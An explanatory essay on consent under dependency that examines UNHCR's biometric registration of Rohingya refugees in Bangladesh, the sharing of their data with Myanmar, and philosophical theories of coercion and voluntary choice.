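# Consent under dependency: when people must hand over data to receive aid or services

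## How people register for aid and what consent is for

Humanitarian registration means recording a person's identity and family details so that they can receive documents, protection or aid. It often includes biometrics, which are body measurements such as fingerprints, iris scans and face images, used to recognise a person. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, does much of this work for refugees, alone or with the government of the country they have reached. UNHCR (2025) reports a pace of over 100,000 people a month across 159 countries. UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026) reports that the agency and national authorities had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers in 2025, down from 91% a year earlier. Over the same period, funding shortfalls cut registration capacity by almost half.

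Many of these people are dependent, meaning they have no acceptable way to meet a basic need except through the party asking for their data. The Rohingya, a minority from Rakhine State in Myanmar, are a clear case. Most lost their citizenship after Myanmar changed its laws in 1982, and over 700,000 fled to Bangladesh from August 2017 onwards. Nearly 1.2 million are now in Bangladesh, according to the UN's World Food Programme (WFP, 2026). They lack legal status and cannot move freely, and WFP's *Rohingya response in Cox's Bazar and Bhasan Char* describes them as "fully dependent on humanitarian assistance".

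### At the registration desk

Rohingya families in Cox's Bazar, the district that holds most of the camps, must meet two requirements before they can be scanned and registered for the first time. According to UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Continuous Registration Exercise*, they must bring documents or other information showing that they are Rohingya, and they need written approval from the host government. Either the Camp-in-Charge, the Bangladeshi official responsible for the camp, or the government's Refugee Relief and Repatriation Commissioner can give this approval. A UNHCR employee sits in the Camp-in-Charge's office at least once a week to take applications and hand out slips with an appointment at one of eight joint registration sites.

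At the registration site, an interviewer begins with counselling. Under UNHCR's worldwide guidance for its staff, *Implementing registration within an identity management framework*, the interviewer should explain why the agency wants the information, what the biometrics are for, what documents the family will receive, and that basic personal details may go to the host government. In an emergency, staff may explain the general process to a group, but they must always discuss consent with each person individually. They should also remind people that taking part is voluntary.

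The interviewer then asks questions to work out who belongs to the family, picks one member as its "focal point" and records how everyone else is related to that person. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* for refugees in Bangladesh lists the other details recorded: name, date of birth, sex, ethnicity, country of origin, addresses, contact details, disabilities, education, languages and work experience. The interviewer reads the entries back so the family can correct them.

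Staff photograph everyone, including babies. Refugees in Bangladesh aged five and over also give ten fingerprints and two iris scans. The "biometric identification" that began in January 2025 for newly arrived Rohingya does not include iris scans. Capture usually takes about 90 seconds. If capture still fails after five minutes, staff should stop trying and record the reason.

Software then compares the new biometrics with those already on file to find people who have registered twice. This is called deduplication, and it differs from the check a person goes through later when collecting food. The Engine Room and Oxfam's *Biometrics in the Humanitarian Sector* (2018) explains that deduplication is a one-to-many search, which requires a large central store of biometrics. A one-to-one check compares a person only with the record they claim as their own, and that record can be stored on a card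 they carry.

At the end of registration, everyone from about the age of twelve gets a card showing their photograph, name, date and place of birth, and Myanmar as their country of origin, according to UNHCR's *Over 250,000 Rohingya refugees get identity documents, for many a first*. The family also gets an attestation covering all its members, including the younger children. Both documents carry the logos of UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government.

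Agencies keep using the biometrics after registration. Prothom Alo's *Over half a million Rohingyas get identity documents* reported that in August 2019 UNHCR began authenticating people at aid distributions in Cox's Bazar by checking their fingerprints or irises against their stored records. WFP provides the food, mostly through electronic vouchers that families spend at its outlets. WFP's *Innovative Digital Solutions* (2022) describes the two systems behind the vouchers. SCOPE manages recipients' information and entitlements, and Building Blocks, a blockchain platform, processes the purchases. Siad's *Challenges and risks associated with biometric-enabled cash assistance* (2024) found that refugees in Kenya's camps must pass a biometric check every month and that their cards stop working if they miss three months of distributions. Haroun, a mechanic in the Dadaab camp, went without one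 month's food money because the scanner did not find his fingerprints. When that happens, his wife scans hers.

Other organisations see the record too. In Tanzania, WFP asks UNHCR for refugees' details shortly before each food distribution, and UNHCR says WFP staff load them onto handheld devices. According to UNHCR's *Case studies to showcase PING*, which describes the transfer software, the details include names, ages and addresses and can include biometrics. WFP then tells UNHCR who collected a food basket. In Bangladesh, UNHCR's stated practice is to let partner organisations verify identities through its own system without giving them the biometrics. The host government has wider access. Authorised officials, including Camps-in-Charge, can already see records according to their function. UNHCR has also announced a new government database, due to roll out in 2026, that will open the data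 to seven public bodies, including the passport department, the Election Commission and the telecommunications regulator.

### Who wants the data, and why

UNHCR's main reason for registering refugees is protection. Its notice for Bangladesh tells refugees that being registered can protect them against arbitrary arrest, detention and refoulement (forced return to danger). With a registration card, they don't have to rely on their word alone to show an official that the authorities already know them as refugees. Registration also helps staff reunite separated children with their families and find people who need particular care, and it is required for resettlement in a third country through UNHCR. Refugees can therefore have their own reasons to want it. Even The Diplomat's *No Fingerprint, No Food* (2025), an opinion article fiercely critical of UNHCR's conduct in the camps, quotes a Rohingya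 person from the agency's publicity: "We want documents for Rohingyas."

WFP needs to know how many people are in a family, and how old they are, to work out what food to provide. It also wants to be sure who is collecting the food. WFP's *Global Assurance Project* (2025) states the goal as assistance for "the right people, always, everywhere", and WFP is tightening its controls in areas including identity management. WFP and UNHCR depend on the same records, so they signed a data-sharing agreement in September 2018. Their *UNHCR-WFP joint update on use of biometrics* (2020) says the agreement made the exchange of data routine.

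Host governments want to know who is on their territory, an interest that UNHCR recognizes as legitimate in its guidance. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists specific purposes for Bangladesh. The data should help the government stop the irregular use of citizenship documents, keep wrong entries off the voter rolls and maintain security in the camps. It should also let refugees buy SIM cards legally. This is UNHCR's account of the government's reasons, written for refugees, and the government might describe them differently. Several of the listed aims are about controlling the refugee population rather than providing aid.

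Donors pay for the aid and want evidence that it reaches the people they meant it for. In 2018 The Engine Room and Oxfam described growing donor pressure to build biometrics into aid, and people in the sector told the researchers that the US aid agency USAID and WFP were both encouraging local organisations to adopt them. In 2025 a UNHCR spokesperson still defended biometrics in Bangladesh partly by saying that they help maintain donor confidence, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025). When aid comes as cash, banks and phone companies add their own requirements. Siad notes that Kenyan law imposes identity checks on anyone opening a bank account or buying a SIM card.

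One set of fingerprints can serve all these parties. The person giving them may welcome some of the purposes and fear others.

### What consent does

People have claims over their bodies and their private affairs. Acts that would ordinarily wrong them by overriding those claims become permissible when they consent. A surgeon who opens a patient's abdomen would be committing a serious assault if the patient had not agreed. A friend who reads someone's letters without her permission wrongs her, even if he tells nobody what they say. Registration involves both kinds of claim, because an officer presses a person's fingers to a scanner and then keeps a record by which others can recognise that person for years.

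Valid consent is agreement that changes what another party may permissibly do. It does not make the act wise, or good for the person who agreed. Some acts are permissible without consent. Doctors treat unconscious patients, for example, and organisations often process personal data on another legal basis, such as a public mandate. But an organisation that relies on consent must make sure it is valid, and medical and research ethics have a fairly standard list of conditions for that.

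Consent requires that the person be able to decide, which is usually called capacity. A five-year-old cannot judge what it means to have her fingerprints stored for life, so under UNHCR's guidance a parent or other caregiver normally consents for her. Under the same guidance, staff should also adapt their explanations for adults who find them harder to follow because of their schooling, mental health or disability.

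The person must also know what they are agreeing to. UNHCR says people should be able to understand the purpose, risks and benefits of sharing their information, and should be told which details will go to whom. A leaflet in a language they cannot read would not be enough, even if it were accurate.

Consent must be voluntary. UNHCR's test is that a person has "a genuine choice" and can refuse or withdraw "without adverse consequences". Read literally, that is very demanding. A shopper who declines a loyalty card loses the discount, but she has still refused freely because nobody owed her the discount. A narrower standard is free refusal, which means being able to say no without losing anything one is otherwise entitled to. Whether a refusal is free by that standard depends largely on what people are entitled to, and philosophers disagree about when pressure, or the lack of an alternative,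 makes agreement involuntary.

Consent must also be specific. A patient who agrees to have their appendix removed has not agreed to have a kidney removed, even if it would be convenient to do both in one operation. Consent to share data must likewise specify which data will be shared, with whom and for what purpose.

The power to withdraw consent applies after a person has validly agreed. It matters for anything that continues over time, such as storing data. UNHCR keeps a refugee's record for as long as the person remains of concern to it and the data are necessary for protection, assistance or a lasting solution. Withdrawal ends the permission from that moment but does not make earlier use of the data wrongful.

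Someone can do everything an officer asks without consenting to it. A driver who hands over a licence at a police checkpoint is complying, and if the check is permissible, that is because the law allows it, not because the driver cooperated. A refugee who puts a finger on the scanner because the queue has moved forward may also be complying without consenting, and an onlooker could not tell the difference.

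A signature alone doesn't establish valid consent. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, but on both views a signature obtained by deception or threats does not make it permissible to do what the person signed for. A signature given at registration may not even refer to consent. Under UNHCR's guidance, people registering at offices that keep paper forms sign or give a thumbprint after hearing their details read back, which most naturally confirms that the details are right. Staff record consent to sharing in a separate part of the database.

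### Three separate permissions

A person registering for aid may have to agree to have their data collected, used to provide aid, and passed on to others. Each of these needs separate consent, because a person can reasonably agree to one and object to another.

UNHCR's guidance gives people a right to refuse biometrics on "legitimate grounds" tied to their personal situation. Staff may then still register them and give them access to aid another way. This is narrower than a general right to refuse, because someone else judges the grounds. Where the host government leads registration, whether people can object at all may depend on its policy.

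Registration data is used for aid when staff work out rations, check identities at a distribution or refer people to services. Under the guidance, staff ask for consent before UNHCR shares basic details with aid organisations for these purposes. UNHCR maintains that during the joint registration of Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, everyone was asked for consent to share their data with partners on the ground so that they could receive assistance.

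Onward sharing means passing data from the organisation that collected it to another body, or from that body to a third. Some of this sharing is part of delivering aid, because UNHCR holds the records and WFP runs the food outlets. A mother who accepts that transfer has not agreed to share her data with the Election Commission. The guidance sets different rules for different recipients. Staff tell people that the host government may routinely receive their basic details, but do not ask for their consent. UNHCR will never share personal data with the authorities of the country of origin, however, unless the people concerned consent.

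All of this assumes that a person can decline. The guidance describes registration as voluntary, but UNHCR also warns refugees in Bangladesh that if they refuse or object to the processing of their data, they may in some circumstances be deregistered and lose protection and assistance. In 2025 The Diplomat reported that 300 to 400 Rohingya families had lost their food aid after refusing biometrics. When refusing means losing food or legal status, which conditions of valid consent can an organisation still meet, and for which of the three permissions?

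## The 2018 Rohingya registration and the lists sent to Myanmar

In June 2018 the government of Bangladesh and UNHCR began jointly registering Rohingya refugees. Bangladesh later sent photographs, thumbprints and other details from this exercise to Myanmar, whose army had driven most of the refugees out in 2017. UNHCR maintains that it asked refugees separately about sharing their data with Myanmar and that they could refuse without losing any aid. In June 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that 23 of the 24 refugees it had interviewed did not remember being asked.

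### Plans for return before the registration

Bangladesh and Myanmar signed an agreement on returns, the "Arrangement", on 23 November 2017, three months after the exodus began. Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that people would start going back within two months. UNHCR (2017) noted that it was not a party to the agreement, although the text mentioned the agency.

Myanmar would take back only people with evidence that they had lived there. Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar-Bangladesh "Arrangement" on Rohingya Refugees*, a letter to a minister in each government, pointed out that many Rohingya had lost such evidence as they fled. It proposed that registration in Bangladesh should itself count as evidence. UNHCR later gave a similar reason for collecting the data.

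In Myanmar's residence verification, Bangladesh sends a list of names with details of each family, and Myanmar officials decide whether each person formerly lived in Rakhine State. The two governments settled the procedure in January 2018. They would treat the family as a single unit, according to Bangladesh's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Physical Arrangement for Rohingya Return Finalized* (2018), and they agreed on a form. The Daily Star's *Refugees need to feel safe enough to return* reported that the form covered each person's name, birthplace, parents, occupation and address in Myanmar, and included a group photograph of the family. The governments also agreed that they could use data from UN agencies "for reference, as and when necessary".

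UNHCR signed its own memorandum on data sharing with Bangladesh that same month. It has not made the text public, saying it needs the government's permission. But UNHCR had good reason to expect Bangladesh to want the data for Myanmar. Its independent evaluation, published in December 2018, noted that the lists would need details about places of origin and family composition that the government had not collected in its first registration.

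Bangladesh's home minister gave Myanmar a first list of 8,032 people on 16 February 2018, without waiting for better data. They were supposedly willing to return, but more than 6,500 of them were living in the no-man's-land on the border, where refugees were protesting against the repatriation plan. According to Radio Free Asia's *Myanmar begins verifying Rohingya refugees on repatriation list* (2018), Myanmar's home affairs ministry checked the list for suspected militants, and the immigration ministry compared the names and photographs with household lists it had compiled every year since 1992. The Irrawaddy reported later in 2018 that Myanmar had confirmed about 1,100 people on the list as former residents.

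The February list cannot have included data from the joint registration, which had not yet begun. Myanmar already knew a good deal about these families, but it could learn from Bangladesh which of them were now in the camps and what their members looked like.

Bangladesh had forced Rohingya refugees back to Myanmar before, in 1978 and between 1992 and 1997, and Human Rights Watch says that UNHCR tacitly condoned those returns. It cites a study by the Stimson Center, a US research institute, which found that UNHCR had put its relations with the two governments ahead of openly addressing the dangers to refugees, and had often neglected basic safeguards, such as interviewing people individually before they went back.

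### The Smart Card and the protests

The joint registration started on 21 June 2018. UNHCR (2018) listed its purposes as protection, identity documents, aid, population statistics and "ultimately solutions". The registration would also establish where in Myanmar people came from, which UNHCR said would help preserve their right to go home voluntarily. Everyone over 12 gave fingerprints and iris scans and was photographed. They also answered questions about their families, places of origin and relatives overseas.

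In return, refugees received what officials called a Smart Card. It replaced two older cards that most of them already had, and they needed it for food, health care and other services. It also offered them some real protection, because it stated, as UNHCR had urged, that the holder should be protected from forcible return.

At the launch, Bangladesh's refugee commissioner, Mohammad Abul Kalam, told a news service affiliated with Radio Free Asia that the card "will play an important role for repatriation". He added that the registration would run in parallel with the repatriation deal and not affect it.

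Myanmar had been pressing Rohingya to accept the National Verification Card, which identified them as non-citizens. Some called it the "genocide card", according to Global Voices' *For Rohingya refugees, ID systems have brought coercion, violence and denial* (2020), and many refugees feared that data from the Smart Cards would end up in the same system. Myanmar's social welfare minister did not reassure them when he visited the camps in early 2018 and said that the verification cards would help to establish the identity of those who returned.

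UNHCR tried to calm these fears. In September 2018 one of its registration officers told listeners of a Rohingya radio show that the Smart Card was not associated with repatriation. The officer said Bangladesh would give Myanmar limited information about who people were and which village they came from, but did not mention photographs or thumbprints, or explain that Myanmar would use the information to decide who could return. In November The Daily Star reported that UNHCR had helped to hold community meetings to dispel "false rumours that the card was linked to repatriation". Days later a report carried by Eastern Eye quoted a UNHCR representative as saying of the data collection, "It is not linked to repatriation."

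UNHCR has since said that Reuters, which first published that remark, left out its context. By its account, staff consistently told people that Bangladesh might share data with Myanmar to check who was eligible to return, and denied only that this was linked to the actual movement of people. The distinction is real, but a refugee who wanted to know whether Myanmar would get her fingerprints could easily have taken "not linked to repatriation" as a no. In early 2019, Internews' *Flying News*, a bulletin that tracked rumours in the camps, listed as "Rumour #1" the belief that registering would allow sensitive information to reach Myanmar's government. UNHCR itself says that the lists Bangladesh submitted to Myanmar from 2019 onwards contained data from the joint registration.

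Some refugees also came under direct pressure to accept the cards. In Fortify Rights' *Refugees fear forced returns to Myanmar amidst threats, physical assault*, a 30-year-old camp leader says that a Bangladeshi officer assaulted him three times during a meeting on 1 November 2018, and that he was hit for not agreeing to the cards.

Two weeks later Bangladesh tried to begin the first returns. Myanmar had approved about 2,200 people, and none of them turned up. An aid worker told Human Rights Watch that she saw camp leaders try and fail to round up families and put them on buses.

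On 26 November refugees in several camps went on strike. They wanted the cards to identify them as Rohingya rather than as "forcibly displaced Myanmar nationals". They also wanted officials and agencies to stop collecting biometrics and family information, and not to share any of it with Myanmar. Radio Free Asia's *Rohingya Refugees Protest, Strike Against Smart ID Cards Issued in Bangladesh Camps* quotes their statement, in which they warned that Myanmar could use the data to label them as "Bengali foreigners" or as members of the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), the armed group whose attacks preceded the 2017 crackdown. The leaders had planned three days of action but called off the protest on the first day, according to Asia Times, after the government and UNHCR agreed to talks.

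Only about 27,000 people had registered by the time of the strike. The total passed 270,000 during the first half of 2019, and UNHCR put it at more than 500,000 that August. The great majority of refugees therefore registered after the strike, when the fear of data reaching Myanmar was already public and UNHCR had good reason to address it during registration.

### What refugees told Human Rights Watch

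Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees in Cox's Bazar between September 2020 and March 2021. It also spoke to 20 aid workers, analysts, local activists, journalists and lawyers who had observed or taken part in the registration. It sent its questions and findings to UNHCR, which replied in May 2021.

Twenty-three of the 24 said that UNHCR staff told them they had to register to get the Smart Card and receive aid, and that the staff did not mention sharing data with Myanmar or checking who was eligible to return. Three people heard only after giving their data that it might be used for repatriation.

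Each family received a printed receipt at the end of the interview. It was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. The receipt, which Human Rights Watch saw, had a "yes" or "no" box for sharing the information with Myanmar's government. One of the three read his receipt after returning to his tent and saw that someone had ticked "yes". He said nobody had asked him. He was angry, but he didn't know what he could do because he had already given his data and needed the services.

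The remaining man did remember the question. He had assumed that UNHCR would let the data go to Myanmar only once people could return safely. He told Human Rights Watch, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card." UNHCR says he would have received the card even if he had refused to have his data shared. Philosophers disagree about whether a mistaken belief of this kind defeats consent.

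Human Rights Watch's sample was clearly not random, which is a bigger problem than its small size. Myanmar had cleared 21 of the 24 people for return, at a time when it had cleared only about one in twenty of those listed. If the 24 had been chosen at random, 23 matching accounts would be strong evidence. They would suggest that at least about 79% of registrants would say the same, allowing for ordinary sampling error.

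If refusing kept a person's name off the lists, a sample made up mostly of listed people would miss nearly everyone who refused. The interviews could not then show how many people refused or whether they kept their aid. They are more informative about listed people, since UNHCR's account implies that these people were asked and agreed. But only 12 of the 21 were on lists from 2019, which drew on the joint registration. The other nine names may have reached Myanmar through the government's earlier records.

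The evidence is also weakened by its reliance on memory. Some of the refugees were recalling an interview from two years before, and had since gone into hiding because their names were on a list. They could easily have forgotten one quick question among dozens. Two of the refugees also gave accounts that partly support UNHCR. One had attended a community meeting where a senior UNHCR official said that the agency and Bangladesh would share information with Myanmar "if you agree". The other said that staff had promised not to share anything without permission, and then never came back to ask for it.

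The interviews are still good evidence that the procedure failed for some people. UNHCR claims that staff asked everyone, so a single accurate memory to the contrary would disprove it. The interviews do not show whether the failures affected a few thousand refugees or several hundred thousand.

### UNHCR's account

UNHCR replied publicly on 15 June 2021, the day the findings came out. According to UNHCR's *News comment* (2021), staff asked refugees two separate questions. The first was about sharing their data with aid partners. The second was whether Bangladesh could share their data with the government of Myanmar to establish their former residence and right to return.

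UNHCR says it ran an information campaign before the registration and then counselled people individually in their own languages. Staff explained that the two processes were not linked and that refugees were free to refuse the second. They confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature. Families who refused were still registered and received the same services as everyone else.

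If all this happened as described, it was a serious attempt to let people refuse freely, because it separated aid from the onward sharing of their data and did not penalize refusal.

UNHCR also had a substantial reason for wanting the data to reach Myanmar. Most Rohingya have no official proof that they come from Myanmar, and its government has long described them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. Without a record of where they lived, they could lose any practical chance of going home. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority of refugees in 2017 and 2018 wanted to return if conditions allowed, and refugees had told the organization the same. Frontier Myanmar's *Some 250,000 Rohingya refugees receive first ID cards* quotes a UNHCR spokesman saying that the registration "is about safeguarding the right" to return.

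This is a strong argument for recording where people lived, but a weaker one for sending the record to Myanmar in 2019. UNHCR thought conditions were not safe for return, and it could have kept the evidence until they were. An aid worker familiar with the process told Human Rights Watch that sharing should have been "out of the question" until there were minimum guarantees. Waiting might have delayed returns, since Myanmar was unlikely to agree to any without checking names first. But refugees might reasonably have disagreed about whether the chance of return was worth the risk of sharing their data, which is why it mattered to ask them.

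### Where the accounts conflict

UNHCR and the refugees disagree most sharply about what happened at the registration desk. A UNHCR official told Human Rights Watch in February 2021 that the question about Myanmar was a tick box on a consent form that every refugee signed. She said staff always asked it and that refugees "understood what we meant very quickly". The refugees said they signed no form. By their account, they answered questions while an officer typed into a computer, and then they received the English receipt.

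These accounts might be partly reconcilable. UNHCR's statement refers to confirming each *family's* consent, so staff may have asked one adult and recorded the answer for the whole household. A wife or adult son could then truthfully say that nobody had asked them. In that case, one family member decided for other adults whether their details could go to the state they had fled. Under UNHCR's own worldwide guidance, staff should discuss consent with each person individually.

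UNHCR acknowledged that in some cases a more thorough explanation might have helped refugees understand the process and its purpose. Its staff also told Human Rights Watch that they had not discussed any specific risks with refugees before registering them. This may be the most important admission, because it does not depend on anyone's memory of a tick box. Leaving out the risks fell short of UNHCR's own standard for informed consent. Even a refugee who heard both questions clearly and answered them freely would have agreed without UNHCR telling her what Myanmar might do with her data.

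UNHCR also accepted that it had not carried out a "full-fledged" impact assessment, a documented study done in advance of how sharing the data could harm the refugees. Its policy requires one before any data transfer arrangement that may weaken the protection of refugees' data. UNHCR says it did several risk assessments before signing the memorandum, weighing the risks against the benefits of upholding the right to return. Human Rights Watch objects that these did not appear to consider the forced returns of the 1970s and 1990s. A former senior UNHCR staff member told Human Rights Watch that full assessments "are generally not conducted", which suggests that the omission was not unique to Bangladesh.

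They disagree about another rule. UNHCR's handbook on repatriation tells staff never to link general registration directly with registration for voluntary return, because refugees may conclude that they have to sign up for return to get aid. UNHCR answers that checking eligibility is different from registering for return. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the rule exists to prevent a misunderstanding very similar to that of the one man who remembered the question about Myanmar.

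The number of people who refused would help settle the matter. UNHCR says the vast majority agreed, but it did not tell Human Rights Watch how many refused. Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* reports that the joint exercise had registered 852,701 refugees by June 2021, and Myanmar now counts 828,824 names on the lists from Bangladesh. The difference of about 24,000 people, or 3% of those registered, is only a rough guide to how many could have refused, because the two counts may not cover exactly the same people.

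A refusal rate that low would be surprising in a population that had gone on strike over this issue. Perhaps nearly everyone agreed, because they wanted to keep the option of going home. Staff may instead have often ticked "yes" without asking. Or people may have refused and ended up on a list anyway, through the government's older records.

UNHCR's database could help distinguish between these explanations. If staff asked the question, the share of refusals should vary between camps and perhaps rise around the time of the strike. If some officers ticked the box by default, their records would show an unbroken run of "yes" while their colleagues recorded some refusals. An independent reviewer could also compare the names of people who refused with the lists that went to Myanmar, and look for the signed consent forms. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its risk assessments had taken account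 of its "prior written authorization to disclose", so there may be letters showing what it allowed Bangladesh to send. Someone could also interview a few hundred randomly chosen refugees, including people who never appeared on a list. Human Rights Watch asked UNHCR to investigate how the 2018 data was collected.

Zara Rahman, a writer on data and technology, had warned in 2017 that biometrics could be used to push refugees to return against their will. She thinks this argument about procedure misses the point. In *The UN's refugee data shame, and what needs to be done*, she writes that real consent is "practically impossible" where one side has so much more power. If she is right, even a perfect set of signed forms would not vindicate UNHCR.

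### What Myanmar did with the lists

Bangladesh sent its lists to Myanmar in six batches between 2018 and 2020, according to DW's *Bangladesh eyes Rohingya return, but hurdles remain* (2025). UNHCR says it played no part in drawing them up, and that only the lists from 2019 onwards used data from the joint registration. It describes these data as analog copies, such as non-digital images of thumbprints. Such copies are harder to search than a biometric database, but a government could scan them.

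Myanmar's checks were slow at first but have sped up considerably since 2021. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reports the latest figures, from a statement by Myanmar's foreign ministry.

| Date | Names on the lists | Confirmed as former residents | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (first list only) | 8,032 | about 1,100 | Radio Free Asia; The Irrawaddy |
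| Early 2021 | at least 830,000 | about 42,000 | Human Rights Watch |
| April 2025 | about 800,000 | 180,000 | DW |
| 31 July 2026 | 828,824 | 308,797 | ABC News |

By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had checked 426,545 people, just over half of those listed. It confirmed 72% of them as former residents of Rakhine, said it could not verify another 113,507, and accused 4,241 of involvement in "terrorist activities".

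The process has been of some value to the people it confirmed, because a government that denies their ethnicity has accepted that they used to live in the country. This is roughly what UNHCR hoped for. The 113,507 may be worse off than before, because Myanmar now has a formal finding to cite against them if they try to go home.

The 4,241 accusations resemble what the strikers warned about in 2018. One refugee had already told Human Rights Watch that, when he learned in about August 2019 that Myanmar had cleared him for return, his name was on a Myanmar government list of suspected ARSA members. He feared the clearance was a trap to get him back and arrest him. It is not clear that the registration data led to any of these accusations, because Myanmar was screening names for militants before the joint exercise began. But the authorities did learn from the lists that people they suspected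 were in the camps.

There is no sign that Bangladesh has forced anyone on the lists back to Myanmar. Human Rights Watch had found no such case by June 2021. Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026) reports Myanmar's statement that the return arrangements of 2018 and 2019 produced no returnees. UNHCR deserves some credit for this because it interviewed people whom Myanmar had cleared to return. Almost all said they did not want to go, and Bangladesh did not force them.

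All 21 of the cleared refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed had left their shelters and hidden in other camps. One said that Bangladeshi security forces had threatened to bulldoze his family's hut if they did not return to Myanmar. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that its monitoring had found no harm to refugees from the data sharing, which is hard to accept if harm includes fear and displacement within the camps.

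The risk has also changed since refugees registered. The army overthrew Myanmar's elected government in February 2021, so the force that drove the Rohingya out now controls the state that holds their data. But the Arakan Army, an ethnic armed group, has captured most of Rakhine, so someone whom Myanmar has confirmed as a former resident might need its permission to live in their old village.

On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). Gambia had brought the case in November 2019, before Bangladesh finished sending its lists to Myanmar.

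Bangladesh sees the judgment as a reason to press harder for returns. On 20 November, Bangla Mirror's *Dhaka eyes Rohingya repatriation within 18 months* (2026) reported that Humaiun Kobir, the state minister for foreign affairs, said the government wanted to secure safe passage within 12 to 18 months and that any return would depend on safeguards in Rakhine. Three days later, Bangladesh was asking Thailand to keep backing the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Bangladesh seeks Thailand's support to repatriate Rohingya refugees to Myanmar* (2026).

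## When having no acceptable alternative undermines consent

According to one simple argument, refugees cannot consent to registration because they have no choice. They need food, and the only organisation that has it wants their fingerprints.

Having no acceptable alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. *Distinguishing appropriate from inappropriate conditions on research participation* (Steel and Wendler, 2022) describes a person whose cancer will be fatal without surgery. She may feel that she has no acceptable alternative and little control over what happens to her, but her consent is still valid, and the surgeon does not wrong her by operating. If a lack of alternatives were enough to invalidate consent, the sickest patients could never validly consent to treatment, and doctors would have to treat them as they treat unconscious patients.

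Something else must distinguish this patient from a person who hands a wallet to a robber. Philosophers disagree about what it is, and their answers matter when people register for aid, because a demand for fingerprints partly resembles both cases.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern work on this question starts from Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). In his analysis, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, a coercer wants to stop someone from doing something and threatens her with a bad consequence if she does it. She believes him and holds back, at least partly to avoid that consequence. For example, a robber threatens to shoot a passer-by if she tries to keep her money, so she hands it over.

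A shopkeeper who refuses to hand over goods without payment does something similar, but on the usual view he makes an offer and the robber makes a threat. A passer-by who refuses the robber ends up worse off than if they had never met, while a customer who refuses to pay goes home without the goods. Telling threats from offers therefore requires a baseline, a situation to compare the proposal with.

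Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and he recognized that "expected" could mean either predicted or morally required. Suppose a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain job. This is an offer compared with the beating the slave predicts, but a threat compared with how he ought to be treated. Nozick thought that when the predictive and moral baselines conflict, we should use the one the recipient of the proposal prefers. The slave would prefer the moral baseline, in which he isn't beaten, so the owner coerces him.

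Michael Gorr went further and judged every case by the recipient's preferences. But nearly everyone would prefer free electricity, and a power company does not coerce its customers by cutting off those who don't pay.

An agency that has demanded fingerprints for years could easily mistake a threat for an offer. Newly arrived families can predict that they will get no food without a scan, so staff may come to think of the ration as something the agency gives in exchange for fingerprints. But if the agency owes families the food anyway, it is threatening to withhold what they are owed, however long it has had the requirement.

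In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer uses the moral baseline. He counts a proposal as coercive if refusing would leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually because the proposer would violate her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. Steel and Wendler, who adopt a version of this view, point out that nobody has a right to survive cancer without surgery. A surgeon who offers to operate therefore isn't threatening to take away anything the patient has a right to.

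Steel and Wendler also compare two dinners. In the first, the host of a government-funded kitchen tells a poor man who qualifies for a meal that he can't eat unless he brings a bottle of wine. In the second, a host invites an acquaintance to dinner at home on the same condition. Both guests can either bring wine and eat or go without dinner. The first condition is coercive because the man has a right to the meal, while the second is part of an ordinary offer.

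Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024) contains a similar pair of cases in a footnote. If a drug company sells a patient the medicine she needs to stay alive, her agreement to pay is valid. But if a thief steals the medicine and makes her pay to get it back, her agreement is at least flawed.

On this view, whether consent is valid depends on what people are owed, and agencies, governments and refugees often disagree about that. A charity with no prior commitments may owe a particular family nothing. An organisation that has accepted public money to feed everyone in a camp is much closer to the kitchen's position. A government that stops people leaving the camp may owe them even more, because it has closed off other ways of finding food.

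David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive even if it improves someone's situation, when the person making it has closed off the alternatives. He imagines an employer who offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on. The job is better than nothing, but if the employer has also been preventing anyone from building boats, Zimmerman compares the offer with what the person could have had by leaving, and counts it as coercive. In Bangladesh, the government restricts refugees' movement and registers them jointly with UNHCR. On Zimmerman's view, the same proposal might be coercive if the government makes it but an ordinary offer if UNHCR does.

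### Choosing because nothing else is acceptable

Nozick later used rights to explain voluntary choice in general, as he had with coercion. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he held that when other people limit someone's options, her choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out the odd implication that if the state has every right to imprison a thief, nobody is forcing him to stay in his cell.

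Serena Olsaretti offers a different definition in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She argues that a choice is involuntary if the person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, regardless of who, if anyone, removed the alternatives. In her example, Daisy is free to leave her city but stays involuntarily, because she would die in the surrounding desert. Wendy lives behind an electrified fence and is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because her city has everything she could want and she has no wish to go.

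On Olsaretti's account, a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Two families may both have no other source of food. If one gives fingerprints only in order to eat, its choice is not voluntary. The other chooses voluntarily if it wants a card to show the police and would have given fingerprints even if the food had come without conditions. Some Rohingya did want documents, so their dependence on aid does not by itself show that they registered involuntarily.

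Olsaretti's definition fits what people in desperate situations say about themselves. A hungry person and a robbed person can both truthfully say that they had no real choice, regardless of who was in the right. But the definition has trouble with surgery, because it would count a cancer patient's consent as not voluntary when the patient agrees in order to avoid an unacceptable death.

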